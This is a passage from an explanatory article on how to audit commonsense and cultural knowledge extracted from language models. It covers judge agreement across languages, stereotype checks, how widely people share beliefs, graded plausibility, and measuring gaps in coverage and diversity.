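| Japan, English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The results for Egypt show why judges should be asked about relevance separately from correctness. Judges accepted 82.8% of the Arabic statements as correct, but only 13.4% were specific to Egypt. The study used Modern Standard Arabic, a formal language shared by many countries, so the model may have drawn on text about the Arab world in general. England's statements had the highest correctness but low relevance, perhaps because the model treats English habits as universal.

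English statements were more often correct for all four of the other countries, but the Japanese-language chains were clearly more coherent than the English ones about Japan, and the Indonesian-language chains had a slight advantage in relevance and coherence. The Japanese-language chains were much shorter, averaging about 4 in length compared with 18, so they had fewer places for errors. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the English chains about Egypt were nearly as long as those about Japan and judges found 96.1% of them coherent.

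The study reports no agreement figures for these labels and used only two judges per country, so small differences mean little. The gap of more than 40 points for Egypt is too large to dismiss for these reasons. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better in Arabic.

Tonga and colleagues then added the extracted knowledge to the prompts of 12 models with at most 9 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from answering without the added knowledge.

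| Help given | Indonesian culture | Arab culture |
|---|---|---|
| Five statements from Mango, an earlier cultural collection | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five English statements | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One English chain | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five native-language statements | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One native-language chain | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead | −3.8 | −4.6 |

The average gains are small, but individual models changed a lot. With Arabic statements, one Qwen model rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on Arab culture, while an instruction-trained Gemma model fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Several others stayed near 33%, the score for guessing among three options, so their results can't be used to judge the knowledge. The Arab culture questions also covered 13 countries, while the collection covered only Egypt.

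According to the study's summary, English chains produced the largest gains, but in these results native-language knowledge helped most on both sets. The Arabic statements produced the only average gain on Arab culture, even though judges had found few of them culturally relevant. Ratings and usefulness can therefore differ, so a project concerned with both has to measure both.

The effect on stories was clearer. Judges rated English stories as more culturally relevant when the prompt contained a chain, for all three models and all three countries tested, but results for native-language stories were mixed. GPT-4o could not replace the judges, because its ratings of English stories correlated with theirs at about 0.4 for cultural relevance and about zero for fluency and coherence.

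A cultural collection also needs a check for stereotypes. Two native speakers examined 30 statements about weddings and deaths for each country and language, with "unsure" as an option. They flagged 20% of the Japanese-language statements as overgeneralised or unfair, 8.3% of the English ones about Japan, and none of those about China. A true rate of up to about 10% could still produce no flags in 30 statements, so the result for China is only mildly reassuring.

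For a project covering several countries, the practical remedy is to extract statements in both English and the local language, then have local people judge a sample from each, because an overall acceptance rate would hide low relevance in one language. Low relevance in one language is a reason to prefer statements from the other or to ask for narrower subjects.

### When people disagree

Judges may disagree because a statement is vague or someone was careless, but people also hold different beliefs about everyday life. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts developed a way to measure how widely people share common sense. They used ratings from 2,046 people, according to *Commonsensicality*, a page from their research group, CSSLab. Each participant said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would.

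In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Whiting, Watts and Tuan Dung Nguyen applied the method to 4,407 statements, with about 23 people rating each one. If a share p of people agree with a statement and a share a correctly predict the majority view, its score is

score = √(|2p − 1| × a)

For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree. The part of the score based on agreement is 0.73, the part based on those expectations, a, is 0.95, and the overall score is 0.83. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 agreed, so the agreement part falls to 0.14. People shared beliefs more about facts, the physical world and statements in plain language than about opinions, social life and figures of speech.

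To see how stable the scores were, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the results, which had a correlation of 0.60. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, since each half contained only about a dozen ratings per statement, but any audit with three judges has the same problem to a greater degree. If 60% of a population accepts a statement, a majority of a three-person panel will accept it only 65% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel.

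Language models are a poor substitute for a survey. In one test, each model's probability of answering "yes" served as its estimate of the share of people who would agree. The best of 35 models reached a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, and GPT-4o reached 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which made divided opinions look unanimous. Combining all 35 predicted the human scores better than any single model, but still explained only 36% of the variation.

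The models also answered as individual participants. Ten of the 35 were better than the median person at agreeing with the majority and predicting its view. The top model, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of participants, while Claude 3 Opus beat about a third. The human majority defined the right answers, so a low score may reflect an unusual opinion rather than a lack of knowledge. The raters were paid online workers who answered in English, and another population would produce different majorities.

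"Correct" therefore can't mean the same thing for every statement. Ice melts in the sun no matter how many people agree, but whether guests should arrive early for dinner depends on the people involved. For statements of the second kind, the collection should record which population the judges came from and what share of them agreed, instead of reducing their answers to true or false.

Persistent disagreement among careful judges indicates that a statement belongs to this second type. The researcher can ask more people and look for a condition that explains the disagreement, such as country or age. For example, a mixed panel may split on "Tipping the waiter is polite" but agree once "in the United States" is added. If no condition explains the disagreement, the share of people who agree is more informative than a forced label.

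### Degrees of plausibility

Judges can also disagree because a statement is neither clearly plausible nor clearly absurd. Baghel and colleagues studied such statements in August 2026. For each verb, a model wrote four sentences that differed only in who performs the action and were meant to range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field.

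Eight students rated 120 such sentences on a four-point scale. They usually recognised the intended order, with average ratings of 1.2, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.9. They disagreed most about the third category, somewhat implausible events such as the hockey player's catch.

GPT-5.1 agreed with the students as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.530 compared with 0.529). However, the best model labelled only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly. A model can therefore agree well with people on average and still judge borderline cases poorly. A collection harvested from a model may contain many such cases, since models tend to overstate how common things are.

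The study also tested whether GPT-5.1 would write better sets when given feedback from a second run of the same model. When GPT-5.1 judged the sets, the share that met every requirement rose from 28.3% to 75.0%, but when Qwen3-30B judged them, it fell from 51.7% to 41.7%. Some of the improvement may reflect GPT-5.1's preferences as a judge, a common risk when a model checks its own output.

Another test examined whether people and language models use plausibility to resolve ambiguous sentences. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". Grammatically, either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. The choices of 86 Turkish speakers shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. In three language models, the shift was weak, unstable or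 in the wrong direction.

The title's claim that language models fail at this in general goes further than the evidence. None of the three models tested was a leading one, and one was a small Turkish version of GPT-2. People chose an answer to a question, while the models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to two continuations. The result is better evidence against using raw probabilities to detect fine differences in plausibility than against current chatbots.

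When an audit uses a graded scale, statements whose ratings cluster near the middle are ones that a yes/no question would sort almost at random. The simplest fix is to add "usually", "sometimes" or "rarely" to each one and ask again. If people still can't agree on the word, the statement should keep its average rating, and the final decision should not be left to an automatic filter.

### What the collection leaves out

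Judges see only the statements that the model produced, so the acceptance rate cannot show whether knowledge is missing. For example, every statement in a collection about breakfast could be accurate even if most of them were about toast.

The largest recent study of this problem covers general topics, not common sense in particular. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein, 2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics connected with 12 countries. Their 1.7 million responses contained 70 million separate claims. The variety of claims had increased substantially over three years, but every model still offered less variety than a web search. According to *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (B.T., 2026), a Danish news report on the study, even the best model was just under a fifth less varied than Google.

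Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, so a stronger model may give a more accurate but narrower collection. On topics specific to a country, what models produced from memory also reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. Tonga and colleagues' judges often preferred the English statements, but they were judging what GPT-4o had written, not what local people would have expected to find. Local judges can therefore be satisfied with a collection that mainly contains what English-language writers consider worth mentioning about a country.

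University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) warns that heavy use of chatbots could narrow the information people encounter, a risk it calls "knowledge collapse". A collection of extracted commonsense knowledge could add to this narrowing if other models train on it.

A researcher can measure repetition by grouping statements with the same meaning and calculating the entropy H of the groups' shares. The exponential of H is the effective number of different statements. If 60 of 100 statements about breakfast mention toast and the other 40 are split evenly among four other facts, H is 1.23 and the effective number is 3.4 rather than 5. A low number for one topic compared with similar topics suggests that the model is repeating itself.

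Detecting missing facts requires an outside source. The researcher can ask people from the relevant group to list what they consider obvious about a topic, without seeing the collection, and count how many of their facts the collection contains. If it has only 30 of 100, more prompts about what it already covers won't help. It may help to name particular regions, ages or occasions in the prompt, to ask in the local language, and to combine several models. The GPTKB experiments showed that repeated runs also produce different material. Augenstein found that letting a model consult retrieved documents can increase variety, though the added statements no longer come from the model's memory. The researcher can add by hand the facts that people listed but every model missed, and these also make good test items for the next extraction.
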